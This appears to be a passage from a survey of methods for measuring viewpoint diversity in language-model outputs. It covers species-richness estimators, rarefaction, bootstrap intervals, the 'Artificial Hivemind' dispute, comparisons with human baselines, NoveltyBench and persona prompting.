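Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied the unseen-species idea on a larger scale. They asked nine models 1,000 times each to name a possible application of language models, and another 1,000 times each to invent a dream job. They embedded the answers and treated two as equivalent if their embeddings were closer than a set distance. They used a smoothed form of Good and Turing's method to predict how many new ideas another 100,000 answers would contain.

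| Model | Applications seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 696 | 3,013 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 165 | 714 | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17 | 48 | 35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 21 | 37 | 57% |

Most of the models had shown about 23% of their estimated range on both questions, but their ranking depended heavily on the question. GPT-4o produced about half as many applications as GPT-3.5, but three times as many dream jobs.

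The 23% is much less certain than the counts. Li and colleagues' predictions were accurate when checked against hidden parts of the data, but those checks used lists of theorems and diseases, and extrapolated to at most three times as many further observations as the method had seen. The 23% depends on extrapolating to 100 times as many. Chao and colleagues consider estimates of the number of species reliable only up to about double or triple the original sample size.

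The estimator may explain why so many models got similar figures. To keep its predictions stable, it limits how much each singleton can add. Under the settings Li and colleagues considered, a model that never repeated itself in 1,000 answers would be estimated to have shown 10% to 15% of its range, even if that range were unlimited. The distance cut-off also depended on how close the answers were to each other, and nobody checked whether the clusters matched what people would call different ideas. The study is good evidence that most of these models can produce more ideas than appear in 1,000 answers, but its estimate that those answers show a quarter of the range is weakly supported.

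### Comparing samples fairly

Larger samples contain more viewpoints, so a fair comparison has to put the samples on an equal footing. *Rarefaction* does this by working out what a smaller sample would have shown. The expected count in m answers drawn at random from the n collected is

k − Σ C(n − xᵢ, m) / C(n, m)

where xᵢ is the number of answers in cluster i and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each term in the sum is the probability that the smaller sample misses cluster i completely. If the car-ban study had stopped at 10 answers, it would have found 3.66 viewpoints on average instead of 5.

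Reducing every sample to the same size can still bias the comparison. Suppose one model has 5 equally common viewpoints and another has 20. On average, 20 answers from each will contain 4.9 and 12.8 viewpoints. The second model looks 2.6 times as diverse when it is four times as diverse, because 20 answers cover 99% of the first model's distribution and only 64% of the second's.

Rarefying to equal coverage fixes this. The researcher estimates the coverage of each sample, then shrinks the samples with higher coverage until they match the lowest. Reaching 64% coverage takes between four and five answers from the first model. Those answers contain 3.2 viewpoints on average, a quarter of 12.8.

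Real data can differ even more. Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, use counts of beetles from two sites in Costa Rica, a young forest with 976 beetles and an old one with 237:

| Basis of comparison | Species, young forest | Species, old forest |
|---|---|---|
| All beetles | 140 | 112 |
| Equal size (237 beetles) | about 70 | 112 |
| Equal coverage (about 65%) | about 31 | 112 |

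The raw counts make the young forest look richer, but the old forest has 1.6 times as many species at equal sample size and 3.6 times as many at equal coverage. These results differ because 84 of the 112 species in the old forest appeared only once, so many more were probably still to be found. For this reason, Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021) recommend comparing samples at equal coverage rather than equal size.

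With equal coverage, one very incomplete sample forces the researcher to discard most of the answers in the other samples. Equal coverage also relies on singletons, so a clustering method that splits one model's answers more finely than another's will distort the comparison. Reporting both versions is sensible, and so is collecting more answers if they give different rankings of the models' diversity.

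All of these formulas assume that the items are independent draws. Opinions extracted from the same answer are not independent, because an answer that mentions clean air is more likely to mention asthma too. Ecologists have the same problem with insects that arrive in a trap together. Chao and colleagues solve this by recording only which species each trap contains and treating the traps as the sample. Each answer can be treated like a trap, so 20 answers containing 340 opinions give a sample size of 20, and a singleton is an opinion found in only one answer.

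### Putting an interval around a count

A cluster count should come with a range that shows how much it could vary by chance. The usual tool, the *bootstrap*, repeatedly draws n answers at random from the n collected, allowing repeats, and recounts the clusters each time. It tends to give counts that are too low, because a redrawn set can lose viewpoints but never gain new ones. For the car-ban answers, the redrawn counts average 4.1 and the 95% range is 3 to 5, so the observed count of 5 is at the top of the range. *One Tool, One Taste?* avoided this kind of bootstrap for its Vendi score because repeated items bias that score downward too.

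Chao and colleagues use a bootstrap that allows for unseen species. Applied to the car-ban answers, it works as follows:

1. Estimate the number of unseen viewpoints with Chao's 1984 formula. The result is 1.9, rounded up to 2.
2. Give these two the probability that the sample missed, which is 1 − 0.905 = 0.095, or 0.0475 each.
3. Lower the shares of the rarer observed viewpoints so that all seven add up to 1.
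4. Draw 20 answers from this distribution many times, and count the viewpoints in each set.
5. Take the standard deviation of these counts, which is about 1.0, and report the observed count plus or minus 1.96 times that.

The result is 5 ± 2, so another 20 answers to the same question might contain about 3 to 7 viewpoints. This interval does not estimate how many viewpoints the model has in total. The same procedure gives intervals for the effective number and for rarefied counts.

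The interval also doesn't include uncertainty about the clusters themselves. Defensible groupings of the car-ban answers had four to six clusters, so the researcher should repeat the calculation for the coarsest and finest groupings and report both intervals.

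## Judging whether the range of viewpoints is narrow

A set of answers is narrow only in comparison with something else. The invented car-ban answers contain five viewpoints, with an effective number of 2.99. The model's range is narrow if 20 residents of a city would give ten viewpoints between them, but not if they would give four.

The *baseline* is the reference set that a researcher compares the answers with, and changing it can change the conclusion. In the field's best-known dispute, which is largely about baselines, two groups of researchers measured nearly the same similarity between models' answers but disagreed about what it means.

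### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang and colleagues assembled about 26,000 open-ended questions from real chatbot users, sorted them into six broad categories and 17 narrower ones, and used 100 of them to test models. They drew 50 answers to each question from each model, turned them into embeddings, and calculated the cosine similarity between pairs.

They first measured how similar each model's answers to the same question were. The average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with between 0.1 and 0.2 for answers to different questions.

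They then checked whether different models give the same answers. For each question, they pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models, picked the 50 that were most similar to each other, and counted how many models these came from. If each model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would come from one model. The 50 answers came from about eight models on average, and from more than ten for some questions.

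In one example, the researchers asked language models for a metaphor about time and plotted the 1,250 answers on a chart. They described two clusters, a main one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. They called the overall pattern an "Artificial Hivemind" and warned that people who keep reading such similar answers may come to think more alike.

### How many clusters the time metaphors form

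Schaeffer and colleagues checked the claim of two clusters on two sets of answers. One was their own 750 metaphors from 15 mostly newer models. The other, which Jiang and colleagues shared with them, had 2,150 metaphors from 43 open-weight models. Neither set is exactly the one used for the original chart.

Schaeffer and colleagues first object to the chart, which Jiang and colleagues made with principal component analysis. This method finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and the chart shows only the top two. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own data, these two captured 25% to 41% of the variation, depending on the topic and the embedding model. In the shared data they captured about 18%. Answers that are far apart in the full embeddings can therefore appear close together on the chart.

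They also ran three clustering algorithms on the embeddings themselves:

| Algorithm | Clusters per topic, 12 topics, 15 models | Clusters for time, 43 models |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | 22–41 | 42 |
| HDBSCAN | 6–17 | 5 |
| Spectral clustering | 4–23 | 4 |

None of these counts is two, but they vary too much to establish the right number. Three other combinations of settings and embeddings did give exactly two clusters on the shared answers. Schaeffer and colleagues call these settings deliberately coarse, but one combination used a minimum cluster size of 10, which is finer than the 15 in their main analysis, and the same embedding model as the original study. When they cut the shared set down to 750 answers, HDBSCAN found two or three clusters and spectral clustering found one to three. The clustering results are therefore weaker evidence against two clusters than they appear to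 be in the table.

Reading the answers gives a clearer result. A language model, Claude Fable 5, recorded everything that each answer compared time to:

| Time is compared to | All 750 answers | The 617 answers with one metaphor | The 2,150 shared answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% |

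The first column adds up to more than 100% because some answers contain several metaphors. In all three columns, the river is by far the most common metaphor, and weaving ranks third or lower. The rest of the answers use many rare comparisons, such as candles, trains and glaciers. The original description was wrong about the second cluster, but the answers are more concentrated than "two clusters" implies.

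As a check, a separate instance of the same model labelled 100 random answers from each set without seeing the first labels. Its labels for whether a river was present matched the first labels on all 100 answers from one set and 98 from the other. Two instances of a model can make the same mistakes, but this is less of a concern here because noticing a river is easy.

The 132 multi-view answers supplied 612 of the 1,229 comparisons in the 750 answers, so leaving them out lowers the effective number of viewpoints from 6.23 to 1.86. In the shared answers, the comparisons are concentrated in even fewer answers. One of the 43 models wrote long brainstorming lists, and its 50 answers supplied 37% of all the comparisons. Leaving out that model lowers the effective number from 7.11 to 2.05.

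An effective number near 2 can also come from more than two clusters. Two equally common metaphors would give exactly 2, but one metaphor with 85% of the answers and ten rare ones gives 1.86. Reporting the top share next to the effective number lets readers tell these cases apart.

Time is also among the topics, out of 12, whose answers concentrate most on one idea. For each topic, Schaeffer and colleagues took two random samples of 100 answers and had the model assign one main idea to each answer. Averaged over the two samples, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time and 72% of those about change, but only 23% of those about nature.

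### A harder baseline for similarity

A similarity of 0.8 is far above 0.1 or 0.2 partly because answers to the same prompt share a topic. Schaeffer and colleagues found that only about one in 2,000 pairs of answers to different prompts reaches 0.8, but those prompts can be as unrelated as writing a blurb for an invented religion and explaining what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Two people answering the same question would also produce texts far more similar than that.

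A harder baseline is the similarity between answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor for time. Schaeffer and colleagues identified such pairs among the shared answers in two ways. For 50 questions, they used clustering algorithms, and pairs from different clusters had a median similarity of 0.72. For 15 questions, they had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of each answer without using embeddings, and pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70. The first method is partly circular because the embeddings both define the clusters and supply the similarities, so its close agreement with the second method is reassuring.

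The table compares these pairs with those in the original study. The first row comes from a test of min-p sampling, a way of choosing tokens that its inventors say increases diversity. The percentages were at least as high with the usual sampling.

| Pairs of answers to the same question | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, all pairs | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, found by clustering | 61% | 32% |
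| Different ideas, labelled by a model | 54% | 20% |

Between a fifth and a third of pairs with different ideas pass the 0.8 threshold, so passing it does not show that two answers share an idea. However, the pairs in the original study pass it 1.9 to 3.1 times as often as those pairs do, and repeated ideas are the obvious explanation.

A rough calculation of how much repetition that would take assumes that pairs with different ideas pass 0.8 equally often in both studies, and that every pair with the same idea passes. For 61% of the original pairs to pass, at least 43% would have to share an idea if the baseline is 32%, and at least 52% if it is 20%. These figures are only a guide because the two studies' pairs came from different models and settings, but they suggest that the harder baseline still leaves substantial repetition to explain.

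No single threshold works for every question. Under the clustering method, the typical similarity between answers with different ideas ranged from 0.26 to 0.90 across the 50 questions, and it was above 0.8 for 11 of them. A request for a short slogan leaves less room for answers to differ than a request for a story. Anyone using a similarity threshold should therefore measure this baseline for each question, by labelling perhaps 100 answers and comparing those with different ideas.

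Even then, similarity is an imprecise measure. Given one pair of answers that shares an idea and one that doesn't, cosine similarity was higher for the pair that shares it about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An average similarity of 0.8 could come from one dominant idea with a few exceptions or from answers that all differ mildly from each other, and telling these cases apart requires identifying the viewpoints themselves.

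It is also hard to say whether eight models among the 50 most similar answers is a lot, because nobody knows what the count would be for 25 people who each answered 50 times. Jiang and colleagues compared eight with one, the count for models that never overlap. Eight is closer to one than to 22, the approximate count if the model that wrote an answer made no difference to its content. In that case, the 50 answers would be like a random draw from the 1,250, and each of the 25 models would have about a 12.5% chance of being absent, so the draw would include 25 × 0.875, or about 22 models.

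### What the evidence supports

The measurements in the original study by Jiang and colleagues hold up. Schaeffer and colleagues tested mostly newer models on their own 12 topics and found an average similarity of 0.805 within each model, so the repetition persisted in the next generation. They also accept that the time metaphors are heavily concentrated and that similar pairs are more common than their harder baseline would predict.

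Neither study shows that models are less varied than people, and the warning about human thought depends on that claim. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and many people would probably choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small pilot on three prompts, but they did not use the results because they suspected that most of the crowd workers had submitted text from a language model.

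Jiang and colleagues published a revised version of their paper in October 2026. The first version, as Schaeffer and colleagues quote it, stated that the responses "form just two primary clusters". The revision describes "two visually prominent regions", which is a smaller claim because two regions can stand out on a chart without being the only groups in the data. However, the phrase "two primary visual clusters" also appears in the revision's main text. The revision also describes the similarity of random pairs as only a reference for scale. Its abstract still reports a "pronounced Artificial Hivemind effect", both within and between models.

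### Comparing the model with people

For a question such as the car ban, the most informative baseline is usually a set of answers from people. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, survey research on how models can represent disagreement. They give two measures for comparing a model's viewpoints with people's:

human-viewpoint coverage = viewpoints that both people and the model state / viewpoints that people state

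validity = viewpoints that both people and the model state / viewpoints that the model states

Human-viewpoint coverage is low if the model leaves out viewpoints that people hold, and validity is low if it produces viewpoints that nobody in the reference group holds. Both measures are necessary because a model can raise its coverage by generating every position it can. The evaluator also has to merge paraphrases before matching viewpoints, because otherwise a model could inflate its validity by repeating a popular viewpoint in different words.

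Suppose a researcher asks 100 residents the car question and sorts their answers under the same codebook as the model's:

| Viewpoint | Residents | Model |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 35% | 5% |
| Phased ban | 30% | 65% |
| Charge instead | 10% | 15% |
| Ban at weekends only | 9% | 0% |
| Full ban now | 8% | 10% |
| Remove parking spaces | 5% | 0% |
| Widen the roads | 3% | 0% |
| Let residents decide | 0% | 5% |

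The residents hold seven viewpoints, and four of them appear in the model's answers, so human-viewpoint coverage is 4/7, or 57%. The residents hold four of the five viewpoints in the model's answers, so validity is 4/5, or 80%.

The three missing viewpoints are all uncommon, and 83% of the residents hold a position that appears in the model's 20 answers. This weighted figure is worth reporting alongside the unweighted one, which counts a position held by 3% of people as much as one held by 35%. The unweighted figure is better for detecting the loss of minority views.

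Neither version reflects the largest difference in the table, because "No ban" counts as covered even though it is the residents' most common position and appears in only one of the model's 20 answers. To compare the shares, a researcher can use the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two columns. Here it is 47%, so nearly half of the model's answers would have to change viewpoint for its shares to match the residents'.

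A small distance doesn't guarantee good coverage either. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people split 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and a model splits 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 10%, yet the model never gives the third answer, which 10% of people choose.

Sample size matters here too, since the model gave only 20 answers. If 20 new residents answered, with viewpoints in the same proportions, they would cover 5.6 of the original residents' seven viewpoints on average, or 80%. The model's 57% is therefore better compared with 80% than with 100%. It is still lower, but sample size accounts for almost half of the apparent gap.

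Validity depends on the number of people in the reference group. A viewpoint that 1% of residents hold has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, so "let residents decide" may have supporters whom the researcher didn't ask. A viewpoint can also be sensible even if no person has thought of it. Low validity is therefore a reason to read the unmatched viewpoints before calling them errors.

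### Whose viewpoints to use

The results also depend on which people the researcher asks. Car owners in the suburbs and tenants in the centre would produce different lists, and a sample that combines them can hide errors. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size in which 80% and 20% choose a particular option. A model that reverses these figures is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group but still matches the overall average of 50%. They also classified 29 papers by aim and reference group. Only four tested the coverage of viewpoints, and none of those did so separately for countries or social groups.

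*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) describes two recent benchmarks that directly measure coverage of people's viewpoints. One is OvertonBench, named after the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable at a given time. Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who created it, treat the viewpoints on a question as a set and use human judgements to measure how much of the set a model represents.

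PluralEval, by Mundada and colleagues, builds its reference set from discussions that people held for their own purposes. Software extracts separate opinions from a discussion and clusters them, and a language model then judges which clusters the tested model's answer expresses. These discussions avoid the artificial setting of a survey, but they represent the people who chose to take part, and arguments that everyone considers obvious may never come up. Errors in extraction and clustering also affect the reference set, so it needs the same checks as the clusters of a model's answers.

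Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking who supplied the viewpoints in such a benchmark, who confirmed them, and what counts as a match. They also advise comparing automatic judges with human ones, especially on viewpoints the automatic judge may not know well. A model that rarely produces a minority position might also fail to recognize it in someone else's answer, which would make the coverage figure unreliable for minority positions, where it matters most.

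### What human comparisons have found

Yang and colleagues compared people's and models' writing without defining viewpoints at all. They used three tasks: listing uses for a rope, naming ten unrelated words, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction of 200 to 250 words. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the human texts at random into two equal halves, a reference half and a comparison half, and collect an equal number of texts from a model.
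2. Turn all the texts into embeddings.
3. Set a radius based on how close the reference texts typically are to their neighbours.
4. Count a reference text as covered if at least one model text lies within that radius, and do the same with the comparison half.

The comparison half shows how much of the reference half other people would cover, and so plays the same part as the 20 new residents. They repeated the procedure with 50 random splits and tested five open-weight models at two temperatures:

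| Task | Models, temperature 0.3 | Models, temperature 1.0 | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 20.8% | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Ten unrelated words | 22.0% | 55.2% | 89.4% |
| Fan fiction | 39.9% | 53.4% | 88.5% |

Every model covered less than other people did, in every task and at both temperatures. The gap was largest for unusual human texts, and combining the models' texts did not close it. The gap appeared in the rope task even though its prompt specified a list of distinct uses, which should have reduced repetition.

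Yang and colleagues also measured the share of a model's texts that lie within the radius of some human text, a kind of validity. This share averaged 94% to 98% for the models and 90% to 93% for other people. The models scored higher because their texts rarely departed from common ideas, so a very high validity figure can be a sign of narrowness.

The percentages depend on the radius. The models' coverage of the rope uses was 21% of other people's at a smaller radius and 60% at a larger one, and it stayed below 100% at every radius tested. Texts within the radius also aren't always similar in content. Human and model judges considered 77% of the covered rope uses clearly similar to the nearest model text, but for fan fiction, only 52% of the covered passages clearly shared a theme and 32% an event.

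Another weakness of the fan fiction comparison is that the models wrote complete stories in response to a prompt, while the human texts came from a fan site where people had written for other fans. The human passages that models missed contained more sentence fragments and more characters from outside the Harry Potter books, and some of that difference may come from the setting. The rope and word tasks are better evidence because people and models had similar instructions. All five models are fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the leading models may do better.

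Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, compared book reviews and found that the results depend heavily on the unit of comparison. They used Goodreads reviews of 100 books. All the reviews date from 2017 or earlier, which rules out the problem that ruined Schaeffer and colleagues' pilot. For each book, they clustered the sentences of 1,000 human reviews into *aspects*, such as a complaint about the plot. They then grouped the reviews, based on the aspects each contained, into five *perspectives*, which are typical combinations of aspects.

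The models covered many of the aspects but few of the perspectives. When a small version of Gemini 2.5 wrote each review as a different invented person, it covered 98% of the aspects and 34% of the perspectives. Across all models and prompts, the generated reviews covered 29% to 52% of the perspectives, while a separate set of human reviews covered 98%. On average, the generated reviews of a book fell into between one and three of the five groups.

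This Gemini model looks about as broad as people if we count only aspects, but narrow if we look at whole reviews. The second result is somewhat less certain, because Majer and colleagues fixed the number of perspectives at five in advance, and a different number might have changed the coverage. Still, the gap between 34% and 98% is large, and it is consistent with a familiar kind of generated review that mentions everything in the same balanced way.

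### One broad answer or many narrow ones

A model can cover several viewpoints by putting them all in one answer or by giving different answers to different users. These are different achievements, and coverage should state which one it measures. In the car example, the 20 answers together cover 57% of the residents' viewpoints, but no single answer covers more than one of the seven. Another model might give the same overview every time, describing a phased ban, a charge and no ban:

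| Model | Average coverage of one answer | Coverage of all 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One viewpoint per answer | 14% | 57% |
| The same overview 20 times | 43% | 43% |

The second model is as repetitive as possible, with a cosine similarity of 1 between all its answers. But a user who asks once learns about more viewpoints from it than from the first model. The first model might give a whole population a wider range of views, but each person would get only one.

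Single-answer coverage is suited to studying whether a model informs its users well, and OvertonBench and PluralEval both concern what a model's response represents. To study the model's effect on a large group, such as whether thousands of students will hand in the same argument, coverage across many answers is more suitable. A researcher who has collected repeated answers can calculate both measures from the same set.

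Researchers can also train a model to give broader answers. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded small models for listing perspectives that match a reference set and for not repeating themselves. When each perspective was matched to the closest one in the reference set, several could match the same one, so they accepted a pair only if each was the other's best match, and then removed both before looking for the next pair. They also masked words from the question, since two opposite opinions about cars will both contain "cars".

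On an entailment-based score, a three-billion-parameter model reached 27.2 when prompted for several perspectives and 46.7 after training. A language model wrote the reference perspectives, and people only reviewed them. The result therefore shows that training can broaden a single answer, but it is weaker evidence that the answer covers what people think.

### When the valid answers can be listed

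For some questions, a list of valid answers can replace the human sample. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked ten models to write about a well-known member of a profession, such as a physicist, and compared the names with Wikipedia's lists. They also asked for proofs of mathematical statements, including the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Mathematicians have found at least 200 proofs of that theorem, so here they counted types of proof.

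Together, the ten models named only 2% to 24% of the people on each list. In ten answers to the same request, a model typically gave 1.9 to 4 different valid names. When asked about a physicist, models chose Einstein most often, and 100 answers included only about 6% of the physicists on the list. In the researchers' example, ten attempts to prove the theorem about primes produced only Euclid's classical proof.

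The percentages for names are low partly because the baseline is a Wikipedia list that includes many people who are notable but not famous, while the prompt asked for someone famous. The size of the list also limits the percentages. If a list had 1,000 names, 100 answers with one name each could cover at most 10% of it. Getting only two to four different names in ten answers is better evidence of narrowness, because a model could easily have given ten. Even so, people might favor Einstein too, and the study has no human answers for comparison.

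Kirsten and colleagues separate *accessible diversity*, which users see when they ask normally, from *latent diversity*, which appears when a researcher keeps asking for new answers and rules out the earlier ones. In the most extreme case, accessible diversity was 1% of latent diversity. A model that gives few viewpoints in ordinary use may therefore still be able to produce others.

With ten responses in each condition, all ten models gave more valid names when the user asked for alternatives, either in follow-up messages or all at once. Follow-up messages worked about as well as ruling out earlier names, and better than a single request for several people. But 22% of the rounds that ruled out earlier names added no new valid name, mostly because the model repeated an excluded one. Some models also began to give invalid names, and for Qwen 2.5 these made up 71%. Counting them would have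 greatly overstated that model's range, so researchers should check validity before counting, even when the list of valid answers is long.

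## Comparing models and prompts

If one model's answers form five clusters and another's form eight, the difference may come from the models or from the way the researcher collected and sorted the answers. A fair comparison meets five conditions:

1. Every model gets the same questions in the same words, and each request asks for the same amount. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) has models write exactly one creative product per request, so that each output corresponds to one person's contribution.
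2. The researcher counts the same unit for every model, with the same extractor and codebook.
3. The researcher pools all the answers before clustering them, and hides which model wrote which.
4. The counts refer to equal sample coverage, and not only to equal numbers of answers.
5. The statistical test compares the models question by question.

Pooling matters because how finely coders separate answers depends on what else they have read. If every answer from one model favours some kind of car ban, a coder may start to separate bans by starting date. If another model's answers range from a full ban to wider roads, the same coder may group all the bans together, and the narrower model could then get the higher count. Pooled clusters also show whether two models with five viewpoints each have the same five.

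Pairing by question matters because some questions allow far more variety than others. Here are invented effective numbers of viewpoints for two models:

| Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 14 |

The averages are 6.0 and 7.3. A t-test that treats the two columns as unrelated samples finds no clear difference (p is about 0.6), because the gap between the models is small compared with the gaps between questions. But Model B scores higher on all six questions. If the models were equally varied, one of them would score higher on all six only about 3% of the time, since 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03.

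Yao used a paired test that also takes the size of each difference into account, and reported the effect as

δ = (questions that rose − questions that fell) / all questions

With 100 questions and no ties, a δ of 0.62 means that diversity rose on 81 of them and fell on 19. Yao also corrected for the number of tests, since comparing many prompts on seven models will produce some "significant" differences by chance.

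To compare prompts, the researcher should keep the model fixed and change one thing at a time. Yao points out that developers often add richer personas and group discussion to a product at the same time, so nobody can tell which made the output more varied.

### Counting distinct answers out of ten

*NoveltyBench* compared 20 models on 1,100 prompts. Of these, 100 were written for the benchmark, in four categories: random choices ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), facts with many right answers, creative writing, and opinions. The other 1,000 came from WildChat, after GPT-4o filtered out requests that allow only one good answer.

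In this benchmark, two answers count as different only if the difference matters to the user, so a story retold with new character names counts as the same answer. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them, and tested it on the other 100. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of these, although the paper's appendix gives 71% for what appears to be the same test.

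To score a model, the software draws ten answers at a temperature of 1. It compares each new answer with one random member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. The score is the number of groups, so it ranges from 1 to 10.

The classifier's mistakes affect this score. If it wrongly separated 21% of equivalent pairs at random, ten answers with the same meaning would score about 2 instead of 1. The real effect is probably smaller because near-identical answers are easy to match, but a difference of a few tenths between models is still weak evidence that one is more diverse.

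A second score, called utility, also accounts for quality. A reward model rates each answer from 1 to 10, repeats count as zero, and later answers count for less because a user may have stopped reading. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score 2.2 out of 10.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.66 | 4.63 |
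| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.76 | 2.36 |

Smaller models usually gave more distinct answers, though GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-4o-mini (3.65), and the 405B Llama scored higher than the 70B one (3.49). Some of the smaller models' variety was of little use. The smallest Llama model gave the most distinct answers of all 20 models but had lower utility than the 8B version.

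For a human baseline, eight of the paper's authors answered the 100 handwritten prompts, and the researchers compared their answers with eight each from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. The human answers were more varied. When asked for the best car of 2023, the eight people named eight different cars, while all five of the GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid.

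The researchers expect eight colleagues from one institution to be less varied than people in general, which would make this an easy standard to meet. But the eight also knew what the benchmark was for, which may have encouraged unusual answers. The researchers also say that one person asked eight times would probably keep naming the same car. The test shows that a model's answers don't resemble those of a group of people, which is a problem only if its users need them to.

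These scores are outdated, since all 20 models are from early 2025 or before. Later work still uses the benchmark. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026) reports a method that raises the distinct score of GPT-4o-mini, also an old model, by 28%. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) adds harder datasets because NoveltyBench's simple prompts often produce short answers with little room to vary.

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) took experiments run on GPT-4o and repeated them on a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model. With identical prompts, the gap in diversity between people's ideas and the model's default ideas was roughly twice as large for Gemini. The two models come from different companies, so this doesn't show a trend, but it is some evidence that the problem didn't disappear with the older models.

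### Whether newer models are more varied

*What and Whose Knowledge?*, the largest comparison over time, found that diversity is rising. It tested 27 models, released between late 2022 and 2025, on 155 topics such as democracy, K-pop and the fall of the Berlin Wall. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests per topic, once from memory and once with retrieved web pages in its prompt, for a total of 1.7 million answers.

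A language model split the answers into 70 million separate claims. The researchers then grouped claims that entail each other. They compared each claim with only the six most similar ones to limit the computation, but the grouping still took about 744 million entailment checks. For each topic, they reduced every model's set of claims to the lowest coverage any model had reached, then calculated the effective number of claims.

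Diversity rose across releases in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families, but not in Qwen. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 made the largest gains over their predecessors. All the models produced less diverse claims than a simple baseline, the top 40 Google results for the topic's name. GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, while the search results averaged 3,110, or 19% more. The true gap is probably larger, because the search results often had lower coverage than the models' claims.

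Larger models gave less diverse answers. Compared with medium-sized models, small ones had about 24% more effective claims and large ones about 20% fewer. The researchers suspect that larger models memorize more and so repeat the same statements, but they didn't test this. Errors could also contribute to the difference, because small models make more mistakes and a false claim counts as much as a true one.

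Retrieval raised the effective number of claims by about 70% on average, but topics linked to the United States, India, Russia, France and China gained more than those linked to other countries. The researchers had searched from the United States. Countries whose topics had more varied search results gained more from retrieval (a correlation of 0.73). The models' claims reflected the English Wikipedia more than the local-language one for five of eight countries, and did not reflect the local-language one more for any of them.

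These results contradict a common belief that models' diversity is static or falling, which relies largely on studies of a single period, such as *Artificial Hivemind*, that can't show a trend. But the rise in claims doesn't show that viewpoints have become more diverse. The 200 requests had different wordings, and any statement about the world counted as a claim, so a model that uses more facts will score higher even if it always recommends the same policy. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave newer models the same prompt many times, the answers were about as similar as those in the older study. Both findings can be true because newer models may use more facts while repeating the same main idea.

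### Personas, temperature and requests for variety

Yao's experiment is the most careful comparison of prompts. It covered 100 questions, seven models and 19 conditions, including five levels of persona detail, one of which had no persona. The other four levels describe the same 20 people, and the model answers every question once as each person.

| Level | What the system prompt contains | Spread of opinions compared with the level above |
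|---|---|---|
| None | "You are a helpful assistant" | |
| Role | One sentence with an occupation, such as schoolteacher | Higher on all seven models |
| Basic | Adds name, age, race, gender and location | No consistent gain, and lower on three models |
| Mid | Adds education, income, religion and politics | Almost no change |
| Pro | Adds a life story of about 150 words | Somewhat higher on all seven models |

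Yao measured spread by the mean distance between the embeddings of extracted opinions. On most models, the single sentence about an occupation accounted for more than half of the gain from "None" to "Pro". Extra detail may push a model towards a stereotype, which would explain why "Basic" sometimes did worse than "Role". In a small test, human judges also found the "Role" answer broader more often than the "Basic" answer (38% against 29% of 84 judgements), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

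Raising the temperature, telling the model to consider diverse perspectives, and merely mentioning age, gender and income in the prompt all had negligible effects. Giving each request one of five personalities, such as "analytical and cautious", had about 37% of the effect of giving it an occupation.

Personas seem to add new opinions, not just new wording. Yao's extraction step removes persona self-descriptions, and "Pro" still produced 46% more clusters than "None" when the samples were cut to equal numbers of opinions. But its answers contained fewer opinions before the cut, 204 per question compared with 338 for "None". Nobody checked whether the new opinions were sensible, and Yao notes that the measures could reward implausible or off-topic ones.

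The two conditions also differ in how many prompts they use. "None" repeats one prompt 20 times, while "Role" uses 20 different prompts. Only the whole set of 20 answers is more varied, so a user who types "You are a schoolteacher" just gets a schoolteacher's answer. Someone building a set of opinions gains more from adding personas than from describing each one at length. When Yao split the 20 personas into four groups, 59% to 82% of one group's opinion clusters had no match in another group. Some of that mismatch is due to chance, as was the mismatch between random halves of the single-request opinions.

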